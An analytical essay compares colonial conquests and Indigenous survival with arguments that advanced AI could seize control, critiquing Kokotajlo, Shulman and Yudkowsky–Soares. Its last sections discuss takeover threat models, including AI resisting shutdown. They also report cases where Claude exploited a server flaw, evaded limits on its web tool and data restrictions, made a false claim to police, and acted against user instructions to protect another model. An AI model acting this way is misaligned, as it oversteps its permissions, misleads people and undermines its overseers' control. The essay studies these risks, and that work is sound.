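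Thousands of Māori died in the Musket Wars, which lasted from 1818 to the early 1830s, and many more became slaves or refugees. The victors made captives grow potatoes to trade for more guns. Pool and Kukutai attribute perhaps 700 of about 4,000 deaths a year between 1810 and 1840 to warfare, and conclude that disease mattered more. But 700 deaths a year for thirty years comes to 21,000, and the population fell by only 10,000 to 30,000 between 1769 and 1840, so warfare could account for much of the early decline.

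The historian Angela Ballara thinks these wars would have happened without muskets, since they arose from Māori custom and old grievances. According to NZHistory, she and the historian James Belich give more weight to the potato, which let war parties stay in the field. Ballara is probably right about the motives. Hongi, for example, had lost two brothers in the defeat of 1807. But the timing suggests that the uneven spread of muskets made the wars so deadly. Easy victories ended once every tribe had guns and had rebuilt its pā (forts) to withstand them.

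### A treaty with two texts

In 1840 a private company was planning to settle New Zealand, and the British government wanted to establish its own authority first. It instructed Captain William Hobson to obtain Māori consent. He and more than forty chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi on 6 February, and over 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*, only 39 of them signed a sheet with the English text, which differs from the Māori one on the main points:

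- In English the chiefs ceded "sovereignty". In Māori they granted *kawanatanga*, or governance, a word formed from "governor".
- The English text guaranteed Māori possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text promised to uphold *rangatiratanga*, the authority of chiefs.
- The English text gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land. The Māori text spoke of selling land to the Queen at agreed prices.

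A chief could reasonably have signed believing that he would continue to rule his own people while the governor controlled the British. NZHistory cautions that the spoken explanations may have mattered more at the time than the wording of either text.

The treaty did not stop the Māori population from falling. The decline was steepest between 1840 and 1860, when the population fell by up to 30 per cent, according to an estimate in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. In the same twenty years, settlers became as numerous as Māori, and 65 per cent of the country's land passed out of Māori ownership.

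### Gate Pā and the loss of land

War over land and authority spread through much of the North Island in the 1860s. By then Māori engineers were designing forts to survive heavy artillery. Pene Taka Tuaia, who planned the fort at Gate Pā near Tauranga, had reportedly learned fort design during the 1845–46 war against the British. He used many small bunkers so that a direct hit would kill only a few people, and he covered the trenches with timber and earth.

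On 29 April 1864 General Duncan Cameron attacked about 250 Māori defenders with 1,700 men. His guns fired for eight hours but killed 15 people at most. When 300 soldiers and sailors then stormed the breach, defenders hidden in the trenches shot them, some from below. NZHistory counts 35 British dead and 75 wounded, about twice the estimated Māori casualties. The garrison slipped away during the night.

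Seven weeks later, 600 British troops caught about 500 Māori at Te Ranga before they had finished digging a new fort. The British won with a bayonet charge (Liddle, *Gateway to Tauranga's History*). Māori could offset Britain's advantage in artillery only if they had time to build forts. They also had farms to tend, while the British had a professional army and could send for more regiments. After the fighting, the government confiscated huge areas of land from tribes it considered rebels.

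The Māori population continued to fall until 1896, when it reached about 42,000. Pool and Kukutai report that child mortality rose markedly in each region after its people lost their land, and took decades to come down. Of Māori girls born in the 1890s, 40 per cent died before their first birthday. Settlers also brought infections to these districts when they took the land, so the pattern doesn't prove that land loss caused the deaths. But it is good evidence that germs alone were not to blame, because by then Māori had lived with many of these diseases for decades.

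Several things helped the Māori population grow again. Māori gradually acquired more immunity, and early in the twentieth century the Māori doctors Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck (Te Rangi Hīroa) ran public health programmes in their communities. Paid work and the welfare law of 1938 improved living conditions. In the 1950s births exceeded deaths by more than 4 per cent of the population a year, close to the biological maximum. The population recovered without Māori regaining their independence or most of their land.

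Land affected where Māori communities remained strong. In 1921 they were densest in Northland and on the East Coast, where poor soil or bad roads had discouraged settlers. The Treaty of Waitangi also became more useful with time, because since 1975 the Waitangi Tribunal has investigated claims that the Crown broke it.

### The Moriori, conquered by Māori

The Moriori live on the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. Their ancestors probably came from New Zealand in about 1500. Davis and Solomon describe Nunuku's Law, a sacred ban on killing that Moriori had observed for centuries.

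In late 1835 a European ship, the *Rodney*, brought about 900 people armed with muskets to the Chatham Islands, where the Moriori lived. The newcomers were from Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two tribes displaced by the Musket Wars. Many were weak from the voyage, and Moriori nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began claiming the islands. At a council of 1,000 Moriori men, the younger ones argued for fighting back because they outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the elders would not break Nunuku's Law, which forbade killing. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved most of the rest.

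Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. Leaving births aside, these figures imply a population of about 1,660 in 1835, of whom 94 per cent died. The first killings account for only about a fifth of the deaths. Slavery, introduced diseases and what Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair, caused many of the others. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* notes that influenza and measles also killed Māori there, but the Māori were free and had the land.

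The conquerors came from a non-European society that had owned muskets for about thirty years. The guns and the ship were European, so Diamond's explanation of why such things existed still applies. But a people could buy a decisive advantage within a generation, without the farming, metalworking or science that produced it. The case shows little about how much the muskets mattered, because the Moriori decided not to fight. It also fits badly with Wolfe's distinction, since the invaders took both land and labour.

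In 1870 a colonial court confirmed the conquest by awarding Ngāti Mutunga 97.3 per cent of the land because they had occupied it in 1840, although most of them had since gone home. The Crown apologised to the Moriori in a 2020 settlement that included land and NZ$18 million. The settlement took legal effect in 2022, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*.

### The Mapuche, who had no ruler to capture

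Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler whose orders many people obeyed. The Spaniards found no such ruler in southern Chile, where the Mapuche lived in scattered communities that chose war leaders and formed alliances when they needed them. *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile* (Dillehay 2016) adopts an older historian's view that these alliances became centralised enough to resist but never enough for Spain to take them over.

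This explanation is incomplete, because most peoples without a central ruler failed to keep the Spaniards out, as Disi Pavlic points out in *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*. The Picunche and Promaucae, who lived just north of the Mapuche, were among them. *Lonkos, Curakas and Zupais* describes how Spain defeated them in an extremely bloody war, made them feed the colony and recruited them to fight the peoples further south.

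The Mapuche also lost badly at first. They fought in large formations, with ceremonies and single combat, and in one early battle 3,000 of them died. But they changed their tactics, and in 1553 they killed the Spanish governor and forced the Spaniards out of all but one of the colony's southern settlements. Americas Quarterly notes that one of their leaders, Lautaro, had been a Spanish captive. Reinforcements from Peru retook the settlements. In December 1598, about 150 Mapuche fighters surprised another governor in his camp at night and killed him. The uprising that followed destroyed more than half of the colony's settlements.

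By then the Mapuche were using small mounted raiding parties, ambushes and forts. Horses had multiplied quickly in the forests of southern Chile and on the plains across the Andes, according to the Museo Precolombino's *kawellu cultura ecuestre mapuche*. When Spanish troops burned their crops, the Mapuche moved to small plots in remote valleys, kept more cattle and planted wheat, which ripened sooner than maize. Disi Pavlic also blames Spanish brutality for turning the whole society against the invaders. But the Spaniards had been just as brutal while they were winning, so the new tactics probably mattered more.

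War with the Mapuche became very expensive for Spain. The Crown began sending Chile 82,500 pesos a year in 1600, and by 1606 it was sending 293,000, to pay for the only permanent army in Spanish America. The Crown recognised Mapuche independence south of the Bío-Bío River at a meeting at Quilín in 1641. Dillehay calls this the only formal treaty of its kind between Spain and an Indigenous people of the Americas, but Machuca Sierra and Gloël question whether the meeting was so exceptional in *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*.

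The Mapuche achieved all this while their population was collapsing. By one estimate, they numbered a million before the Spaniards came and under 150,000 afterwards.

### The Comanche and Siam

The Comanche owed much of their power to horses, which Europeans had brought to the Americas. They moved onto the southern Plains of North America in the early eighteenth century, hunted bison on horseback and traded horses for guns. The historian Pekka Hämäläinen calls the result an empire. For more than a century, Comanche bands raided and traded across Texas, New Mexico and northern Mexico, and colonial governments there often had to give them gifts to keep the peace. They did this without a central state and despite heavy losses to smallpox in 1780–81.

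Horses also harmed the Comanche. The Wilson Quarterly's *Revising Indian History* summarises Hämäläinen's argument that the huge horse herds of the southern Plains competed with bison for the land along the rivers and helped cause the bison's decline. Drought, cholera and commercial hunters made matters worse. The Comanche stayed independent for a century and a half, but their population fell from a peak that Hämäläinen puts at about 40,000 to only a couple of thousand by 1875, when the last free bands surrendered to the US Army.

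Siam, now Thailand, had a central government and had exchanged diseases with the rest of Eurasia for centuries. It survived by making concessions. In 1855 it signed a treaty with Britain that limited its tariffs and exempted British subjects from its courts. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, replaced hereditary provincial lords with salaried officials and built a modern army. Even so, French gunboats reached Bangkok in 1893, and Siam had to surrender its territory east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed to leave the centre of the country alone as a buffer between their colonies. Japan, which was richer and further from any European colony, reformed faster after American warships arrived in 1853, and defeated Russia in 1905.

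Siam and, for a time, Ethiopia reformed and kept their independence, but reform did not always protect a state. Burma and Vietnam, on either side of Siam, had long-established monarchies and tried some of the same reforms, yet Britain took Burma and France took Vietnam. Siam's position between the two rival empires probably mattered as much as its king's ability.

### How quickly populations can grow back

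The best figures on recovery come from Brazil. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses censuses of 238 Indigenous societies, some going back more than a century. For 22 of these societies, the estimated population before peaceful contact was on average 5.5 times the population at contact. Another set of 24 shrank by an average of 43 per cent after contact. Together, the two averages suggest that only about a tenth of the people were left at the lowest point, though they come from different sets of societies.

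Populations reached their lowest point an average of nine years after contact. Most then began to grow rapidly, at nearly 4 per cent a year according to Walker and colleagues, a rate that doubles a population in about eighteen years. Some of the growth came from groups merging, but much of it came from births.

Half of the societies with suitable records had fallen to 108 people or fewer. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, a group of two almost always died out within a hundred years, while a group of more than 500 almost never did. Raising birth rates improved a group's chances slightly more than lowering death rates by the same amount. The 101 Moriori alive in 1862 were at about the size where luck and a few births could determine whether a group survived.

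These encouraging results describe only peoples who survived. Hamilton and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of Brazil's known societies disappeared after colonisation began. About 85 per cent of the surviving populations have grown since contact, but these make up only about 21 per cent of the original societies.

Even so, the speed of the rebound in Brazil makes it harder to blame disease alone for the Māori decline, which lasted more than a century after Cook's visit. Indigenous Brazilians in the twentieth century had medicines that nineteenth-century Māori lacked, but Hamilton and colleagues found no link between a society's growth after the crash and its year of contact or distance from a town. Many of the Brazilian societies still had land to hunt and farm, while Māori were losing theirs.

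Indigenous populations eventually grew in Mexico and the United States. Mexico's census counted about 2.3 million speakers of Indigenous languages in 1930 and 7.4 million in 2020, though their share of the population fell from 16 to 6 per cent. The US census counted about 237,000 American Indians in 1900, when their population was near its lowest point. In 2020, 9.7 million people reported being American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, but births explain only part of that increase.

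### Who counts as a member

A census count can change because the question changes or because people answer it differently. The US count of American Indians and Alaska Natives rose from about 827,000 in 1970 to 1.42 million in 1980, or 5.6 per cent a year. Even a natural increase of 4 per cent a year would have brought the total to only 1.22 million. The other 200,000 must have been mostly people whom earlier censuses had missed or who now described themselves differently.

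The Moriori count changed even faster. The number of people who named Moriori as a tribal affiliation in New Zealand's census rose from 105 in 1991 to 945 in 2006, or nearly 16 per cent a year. A television documentary in 1980 had shown that the Moriori had not died out, and families who had kept quiet about their ancestry, or knew little of it, started to claim it. The number then fell to 738 in 2013, and neither change is a good measure of births and deaths.

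Intermarriage can raise or lower a people's recorded population. *'Improving' the Māori* (Riddell 2000) reports that New Zealand's 1896 census listed 39,854 Māori and, separately, 5,762 "half-castes", whom officials described as living either as Māori or as Pākehā. Placing people with the Pākehā reduced the Māori total even though no one had died. Today the children of mixed families can choose to be Māori, so intermarriage may increase the total.

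New Zealand now publishes two counts of its Māori population. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* reports that about 932,000 people identified as Māori in June 2025 and 1,036,000 were of Māori descent, some of whom do not identify as Māori. The number who identified as Māori grew by 20,900 in the year to June 2021. Scoop's *Māori Population Estimates* attributes 13,150 of this growth to births exceeding deaths, and the other 37 per cent came from migration and changes in identification.

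Changing the wording of a census question can also make a people seem to shrink. Chile's 1992 census asked whether people felt they belonged to an Indigenous culture, and about 928,000 of those aged 14 and over chose Mapuche. The 2002 census asked whether they belonged to an Indigenous people, and only about 604,000 people of all ages chose Mapuche. El Ciudadano's *Census 2024* reports 2.1 million Indigenous people in Chile, about 1.6 million (77 per cent) of them Mapuche. In Mexico, about 23 million people called themselves Indigenous in 2020, three times the number who spoke an Indigenous language.

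Such figures are good evidence that identities have survived. They are much weaker evidence of how fast a population recovered, especially after about 1960.

### Comparing the cases

| People | Epidemic exposure | Weapons gap at contact | Time to adapt | Political organisation | What the colonisers wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno | Disputed before 1518, then smallpox | Wide | Very little | Chiefdoms | Gold and labour | Near-annihilation; descendants survive |
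| Nahua of central Mexico | Severe and repeated | Wide | Two years | Empire and subject cities | Tribute, silver and labour | Conquest and huge losses, then regrowth |
| Tasmanian Aboriginal people | Outbreaks, poorly recorded | Wide, but less so in ambushes | About 20 years | Small bands | Pasture | Near-annihilation; descendants survive |
| California's Native nations | Severe | Wide | Up to 80 years | Many small communities | Labour, then land and gold | Conquest, loss of about nine-tenths, then regrowth |
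| Māori | Serious, but spread over decades | Wide, then much narrower | About 70 years | Independent tribes | Trade, then land | Conquest, loss of over half, then regrowth |
| Moriori | Serious | Wide | Very little after the invasion | Small tribes that banned killing | Land and slaves | Near-annihilation; descendants survive |
| Mapuche | Severe | Wide, then narrower | Decades of war | Local groups in alliance | Gold and labour | Independence until 1883, despite huge losses |
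| Comanche | Severe | Fairly narrow once they had horses | Over a century | Allied bands | Peace and trade, then land | Independence until 1875, then near-annihilation; descendants survive |
| Siam | Little that was new | Wide by 1850 | Centuries of trade | Central monarchy | Trade and border provinces | Independence, with loss of territory |

The peoples who stayed independent for generations made conquest cost more than it seemed to be worth. Spain's payments to its army in Chile are direct evidence of that cost. But conquest could later become worthwhile. Chile, the United States and New Zealand's settlers all wanted land that earlier colonisers had been willing to leave alone, and they had railways, better guns or far greater numbers to help them take it.

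Time to adapt helped, but it was partly a result of success. The Mapuche had decades to learn cavalry warfare because they had survived the first attacks. Time alone was also not enough. Coastal Californians had known Europeans for nearly eighty years when the gold rush began, and the Moriori had first met a British crew in 1791, but neither had acquired the means to defeat an invasion. Political organisation explains the outcomes even less well, since the successes include both a monarchy and loose alliances, as do the failures once Burma, Vietnam and the Picunche are counted.

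Populations grew again when the survivors had food, some protection from disease and the chance to raise children, whether or not they ruled themselves. The Māori population recovered under a settler government, while the Comanche population declined when the Comanche were still independent. Identity was harder to destroy than population or independence, and every people in the table has living descendants who claim that identity.

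### What famous cases leave out

These nine cases are not a random sample. Some are well known because the outcome was terrible, and others are useful here because they turned out differently. The table can therefore suggest explanations, but it cannot show how often a people in a given position survived.

Spanish failures are easy to overlook. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have reached Mexico. He is far less well known than Cortés. If, to use invented numbers, 5 of 20 such expeditions succeeded, and writers remembered four of the successes and one of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 25 per cent. The opposite error is also possible. Many small peoples disappeared before anyone wrote down their names, which makes survival look more common than it was.

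The boundaries of a case can depend on its outcome too. The Picunche spoke the same language as the Mapuche, and a historian who treated them as one people would record a partial conquest instead of a successful defence. The anthropologist Guillaume Boccara argues that the Mapuche became a distinct people through the war itself. Dillehay replies that they already had a shared identity, which the war strengthened. A fairer comparison would start with every society that colonial expeditions attacked in a given region and period, and define each as it was when the expedition arrived.

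## How arguments about AI use colonial conquest

Arguments about AI draw mostly on the famous conquests, especially those of Mexico and Peru. They usually concern the capability gap between the two sides and have three steps:

1. A modest advantage in technology, planning or diplomacy has let small forces subdue much larger societies.
2. Advanced AI systems could have an advantage of that size over humans, or a greater one.
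3. Starting with a small share of the world's resources would therefore not stop such systems from taking control.

The first step is a claim about history, and the second is a forecast. The third follows only if AI and humans would resemble the two sides in colonial contact in the ways that affected the outcome.

The conclusion is only about losing control. To predict human extinction, a writer must also claim that AI systems in control would want people dead or would use up what people need to live. The conquests alone do not establish this, since Spain ruled both Hispaniola, where Taíno society collapsed, and central Mexico, where a million people kept their towns and lords.

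### Kokotajlo's four lessons

Daniel Kokotajlo published an influential version of the argument through the research group AI Impacts in February 2020. He was answering people who thought AI could take over only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He later named one form of this view "The China Argument". The reasoning is that China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so AI would also need to be far more capable than any person.

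Kokotajlo thinks Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque are counterexamples. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even if it:

- has a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power;
- has technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', but not much better;
- knows very little about the world when it starts;
- is disunited.

Kokotajlo includes cunning because he doubts that equipment was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them fully and left, the warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Spaniards also had experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had apparently heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo later tentatively offered Japan as a contrast. Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government before American warships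 arrived in 1853, and Japan kept its independence despite a wide gap in technology.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. In the AI version, humans with AI advisers might defeat other humans, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

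Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, that he had not investigated the cases in detail and that they proved nothing about AI. He had first heard of Albuquerque the morning he wrote this, while looking for a third conqueror to go with Cortés and Pizarro. He denied cherry-picking, arguing that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades seemed too many for a coincidence. But a search for successful conquerors will find some even if most expeditions fail.

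### Would losing nine-tenths of its people disable a society?

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the essay, objected that Old World diseases had destroyed the American empires and that Spanish technology and strategy had played a relatively small part. He added that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, and that Albuquerque captured ports, not whole civilisations. If he was right, the conquests are a precedent for catastrophe by disease, and are weak evidence about what small forces with slightly better weapons can do.

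Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even after losing 90 per cent of their people, the Aztecs and Incas would have been vastly stronger on paper than the invaders. After such an epidemic, a force that could have conquered a region 10,000 times its size would instead have conquered one 1,000 times its size, which is almost as surprising. He added a caveat to his essay, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. One of them, Charles Mann's *1493*, gives smallpox a large part in Cortés's victory, which Kokotajlo thinks is an exaggeration.

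Kokotajlo and Barnett both accepted another reader's summary of their main disagreement. Kokotajlo assumed that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses about 90 per cent of its power. Barnett thought it would lose something like 99.9 per cent, because its chain of command would collapse and the survivors could no longer coordinate.

The table starts with Kokotajlo's ratio of 10,000 to 1 and shows how much this matters. The last column assumes that power varies with the cube of population, so that a 90 per cent loss of people becomes a 99.9 per cent loss of power (0.1³ = 0.001).

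| Share of people lost | Defenders' strength relative to the invaders, if power falls in proportion | The same, if power falls with the cube of population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 25% | 7,500 | About 4,200 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 |

In the discussion after his talk, Kokotajlo said that from a list of the Spaniards' equipment he would have expected them to beat a force about ten times their size. Their victory would therefore need little further explanation if a 90 per cent loss really had left them outnumbered only ten to one, but a great deal if they were still outnumbered 1,000 to one.

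Mexico's 90 per cent population decline took about a century and was far from complete when Tenochtitlan fell in 1521. The evidence McCaa collected suggests that the first epidemic killed between a quarter and a half of the people, so the middle rows are relevant here. Even under Barnett's steeper rule, the defenders would have kept more than 1,000 times the invaders' strength. The same comparison is impossible for Peru because nobody knows whether smallpox had arrived before Pizarro.

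A society might also break down suddenly once its losses pass some threshold. Another of Kokotajlo's critics argued that an army usually collapses after losing a quarter of its men, but the Mexica kept fighting after such losses. After smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, they chose a new ruler, won a major battle during the siege and held out for eleven weeks. Their government also continued after they surrendered. According to The New York Review of Books, Cuauhtemoc agreed that the Mexica would keep the imperial administration running in return for exemption from taxes, though no copy of the agreement survives.

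The Mapuche are a harder case for Barnett because they kept Spain out even though they may have lost four-fifths of their people. Taíno society did break down after losing about nine-tenths of its people, but by then the colonists had divided the survivors among hundreds of masters. Kokotajlo was therefore closer to the truth on their central disagreement, since heavy losses did not by themselves stop a society from functioning. However, the death of a single ruler could start a civil war in a state as centralised as the Inca empire.

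Kokotajlo was also right that smallpox killed people on both sides in Mexico, which Barnett had disputed. But Kokotajlo's ratio is still misleading because Cortés never fought the Aztec empire with Spaniards alone.

### Which lessons survive

| Kokotajlo's lesson | Evidence from the conquests | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny share of resources | About 900 Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan, with at least 24,000 allies and supplies from overseas | Yes, but only as a description of how the conquest began |
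| A modest advantage | Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in close combat; Albuquerque's advantage was smaller, and he took ports | Doubtful for the conquest of empires |
| Little knowledge at the start | Cortés knew little about Mexico, but Moctezuma knew even less about Spain | Partly, since the invaders were still better informed |
| Disunity | Spaniards fought one another, but most of the men sent to arrest Cortés joined him | Yes, if rivals can settle their quarrels in time |

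Much of the disagreement about the second lesson comes from the word "modest". One reader cited Devereaux's view that American armies were thousands of years behind Eurasian armies in military technology. Kokotajlo explained elsewhere that by "modest" he meant an advantage that looked small on paper, and he agreed that it was very large when judged by its results.

This makes his claim easier to defend but harder to use in a forecast. The apparent size of a gap may not show in advance whether it will be decisive. Italy, for example, had far more industry than Ethiopia in 1896 but lost at Adwa. The conquests are therefore a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of strength, whichever side they favour.

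The idea that a conqueror can start small and grow holds up better. In the discussion after the talk, one reader compared conquest to the spread of an epidemic. If each victory gains the conqueror more support than it loses, the final size of the conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. A force of 500 that grows by half after every campaign has nearly 29,000 members after ten. If it instead shrinks by a tenth each time, it has about 174.

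This model fits the fall of Tenochtitlan well, including the days in mid-1521 when most of the allies went home after a defeat and then came back. It also implies that a small change in luck could ruin an expedition. Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. In an earlier comment, he had estimated one or two failures for every success.

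Another reader observed that large premodern empires seemed to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the few that grew larger through conquest soon split apart.

The historical premise is true in the narrower sense that small forces have occasionally gained control of much larger societies when those societies were divided and the newcomers could win battles, attract allies and replace their losses. These conquests cannot establish whether AI systems could do the same.

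### Later writers

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI. Shulman used Kokotajlo's comparison but emphasized allies most. In his account, Spanish technology won local battles, which made the Spaniards a Schelling point, a choice people converge on because they expect others to choose it too. Groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and did most of the fighting, then gradually lost their independence. Shulman thinks human factions pursuing their own interests might likewise do much of the work of subduing humanity.

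This matches what Oudijk and Restall found about the Spanish conquests, and it holds even if the Spaniards were not much stronger than the Aztecs. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which allied with some Indian rulers against others. Bengal is arguably the better precedent for Shulman's purpose, because the Company rose from junior partner to ruler there without the help of a new disease.

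In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence would use technology that humans had not thought possible. They say this is what usually happens when groups with different levels of technology meet, and they compare it to "the Aztecs facing down guns". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* and Transformer's *Book Review* both quote this passage. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the book imagines Aztecs confidently awaiting the Spaniards, unaware that guns exist.

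Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know what means an AI would use, so they need only show that the weaker side can fail to foresee what will defeat it. The Mexica did face weapons they had never seen, but guns are a poor example because Cortés had few of them and relied more on steel swords.

The surprise also wore off, and the Mexica soon adapted their tactics but still lost. "Usually" is also too strong, since many Asian states already had guns when Europeans arrived, and Māori and the Mapuche had time to adopt new weapons and tactics. Lawfare's December 2025 review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of the questions Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

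An essay from January 2026, written with extensive help from AI, collects precedents for thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong. Its examples of the danger of unequal power include the British in Australia, Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans in England and the European division of Africa. It argues that in such encounters the stronger side often dictates the future and leaves the weaker side no control over it.

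These precedents show that such things have happened, but not how often, because the essay includes only cases in which the stronger side won. Its passage on Africa, for example, leaves out Ethiopia's victory over Italy. Two of its other cases are more instructive because control passed gradually. The East India Company began as a trading firm and later came to rule territory in India. In China in 1644, a Ming general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him defeat rebels, and the Manchus stayed to rule the country.

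### From losing control to dying out

Patel also said that much of the value of a conquered region lies in its people, so a human conqueror who wants that value has to keep them alive, while an AI might not have that reason to keep people alive. Shulman answered that it depends, partly because a pointless fight can leave both sides worse off than bystanders.

Patel's description of human conquerors fits central Mexico but not the colonies where settlers wanted land. It did not always hold even where conquerors wanted workers, so being useful to them gave only partial protection. Michigan Public (2021), describing a book by the historian Fernando Cervantes, reports that in 1526 the Council of the Indies, which advised the Spanish Crown, complained that colonists had turned many islands into "veritable wastelands". The Crown wanted converts as well as gold, but often chose to overlook the deaths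 because it needed money for its wars.

Soares argues directly that AI could cause human extinction. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Settler colonialism is the closest parallel, because it destroyed people's food sources whether or not anyone meant to starve them. Miners in California ruined salmon rivers, and sheep in Australia trampled edible plants.

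The parallel supports one of Soares's points, that newcomers can bring a people close to annihilation by taking what it lives on. It does not show that indifference alone leads to extinction, because settlers in both places also killed people deliberately, and the Native peoples of both have living descendants. Many small societies in Brazil did disappear after colonisation, but no population anywhere near as large as humanity died out in the colonial cases.

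### Advice for the weaker side

Most of these writers ask how the stronger side won, but Claire Zabel asks what the weaker side could have done. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, she writes as a layperson and compares the Mexica, Māori and Aboriginal Australians.

Her account of Moctezuma's choices shows why hindsight helps so little. Killing Cortés might have gained time or provoked a worse invasion. Fighting on might have preserved independence for a while, but with terrible losses. A quick alliance might have saved lives, as it may have done for Tlaxcala, but it might also have helped one Indigenous people while harming others. Moctezuma did not know that Cortés was acting without the king's approval, or that the next Spanish commander might behave differently.

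Zabel thinks Māori fared better than Aboriginal Australians because they had muskets, strong forts, goods to trade and leaders with whom the British could negotiate. Timing helped as well. Britain colonised New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when a humanitarian movement had made the treatment of Aboriginal people an embarrassment. From the three cases she draws several lessons for a people facing a stronger power:

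- adopt its technology quickly;
- coordinate as well as possible;
- learn its language, customs and internal divisions;
- be worth more as a trading partner than as a conquest;
- make clear that conquest would be costly, if possible without violence that might provoke reprisals.

The histories of the Māori and the Mapuche support the advice about technology, but technology can also turn the weaker side against itself. The first Māori tribes to acquire muskets used them against their neighbours, and two of the tribes displaced by those wars went on to conquer the Moriori.

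Coordination is less consistently helpful than Zabel suggests. The Mapuche benefited because they could fight together without a ruler whom the Spaniards could capture, while Pizarro captured Atahualpa and used his authority against the Inca. Siam, however, relied on a strong monarchy. The outcome depended on whether an invader could take over the system that held a society together.

Events in Chile give good support to the advice about imposing costs, since Spain paid for a permanent army there and then recognised Mapuche independence. Zabel's warning about violence is harder to assess. She suggests that reprisals for Aboriginal resistance contributed to the catastrophe in Tasmania, but according to Ryan, colonists committed most of their killings of Aboriginal people before martial law began. The Moriori chose not to fight, and their invaders killed or enslaved most of them.

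One reader told Zabel that a quick alliance looked like a fairly safe strategy in hindsight, since the Spaniards had not come to commit genocide and respected legal agreements. She replied that the Mexica could hardly have known this, and that the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour more than trade. Tlaxcala's experience gives some support to both views, since its alliance brought it better terms than most of Mexico received, but those terms were gradually lost.

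## Where a gap between humans and AI would differ from colonial gaps

Zabel's advice assumes that the weaker side can copy the stronger side's technology, trade with it and make conquest difficult. Māori and the Mapuche did some of this against human opponents. AI systems would differ from colonists in at least seven ways. Some of these differences suggest that the colonial record is too pessimistic a guide, and others suggest that it is too optimistic.

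| In colonial contact | With AI systems | Effect on the danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| No colonised people made its colonisers | People design, train and host the systems | Lower, while human control works |
| The gap lay in tools and institutions | The gap could lie in intelligence itself | Higher |
| Both sides shared a biology, so they could exchange diseases and have children together | There is no shared biology | Lower for accidental epidemics, higher in other ways |
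| Reinforcements came by ship or by birth | Software copies quickly | Higher, within the limits of hardware |
| Newcomers needed interpreters | Systems learn from human writing | Neither on its own |
| Colonisers often needed local labour | Systems need human labour now but may not later | Lower now, possibly much higher later |
| Some peoples could appeal to a distant public or court | No outside authority would remain after a takeover | Higher |

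### Systems that people build and run

AI developers choose what a system learns from, test it before release and decide which other computers it can reach. The Taíno could not study Columbus's men before they landed, change what they wanted or stop their ships. AI systems also run on chips and electricity that people own, whereas the Mexica did not control the ports the Spaniards used.

This is the strongest reason to think the AI case is safer, but it depends on humans keeping control of AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour in training. The system may learn an aim that fits those rewards in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer restrictions, so a capable system could have a reason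 to resist being switched off.

Some sceptics argue that the comparison with conquest fails because AI has no aims of its own. Conquistadors wanted gold and land, they say, while an AI system produces nothing until someone gives it a request. On this view, the danger comes from careless human use.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the strongest form of this reply. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its AI system, Claude, took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic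 says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a Claude model told a police department it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in a homicide case.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Most of these actions look like attempts to finish a task, so they are poor evidence of a lasting ambition. Other case studies from Anthropic come closer to showing one. They describe models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

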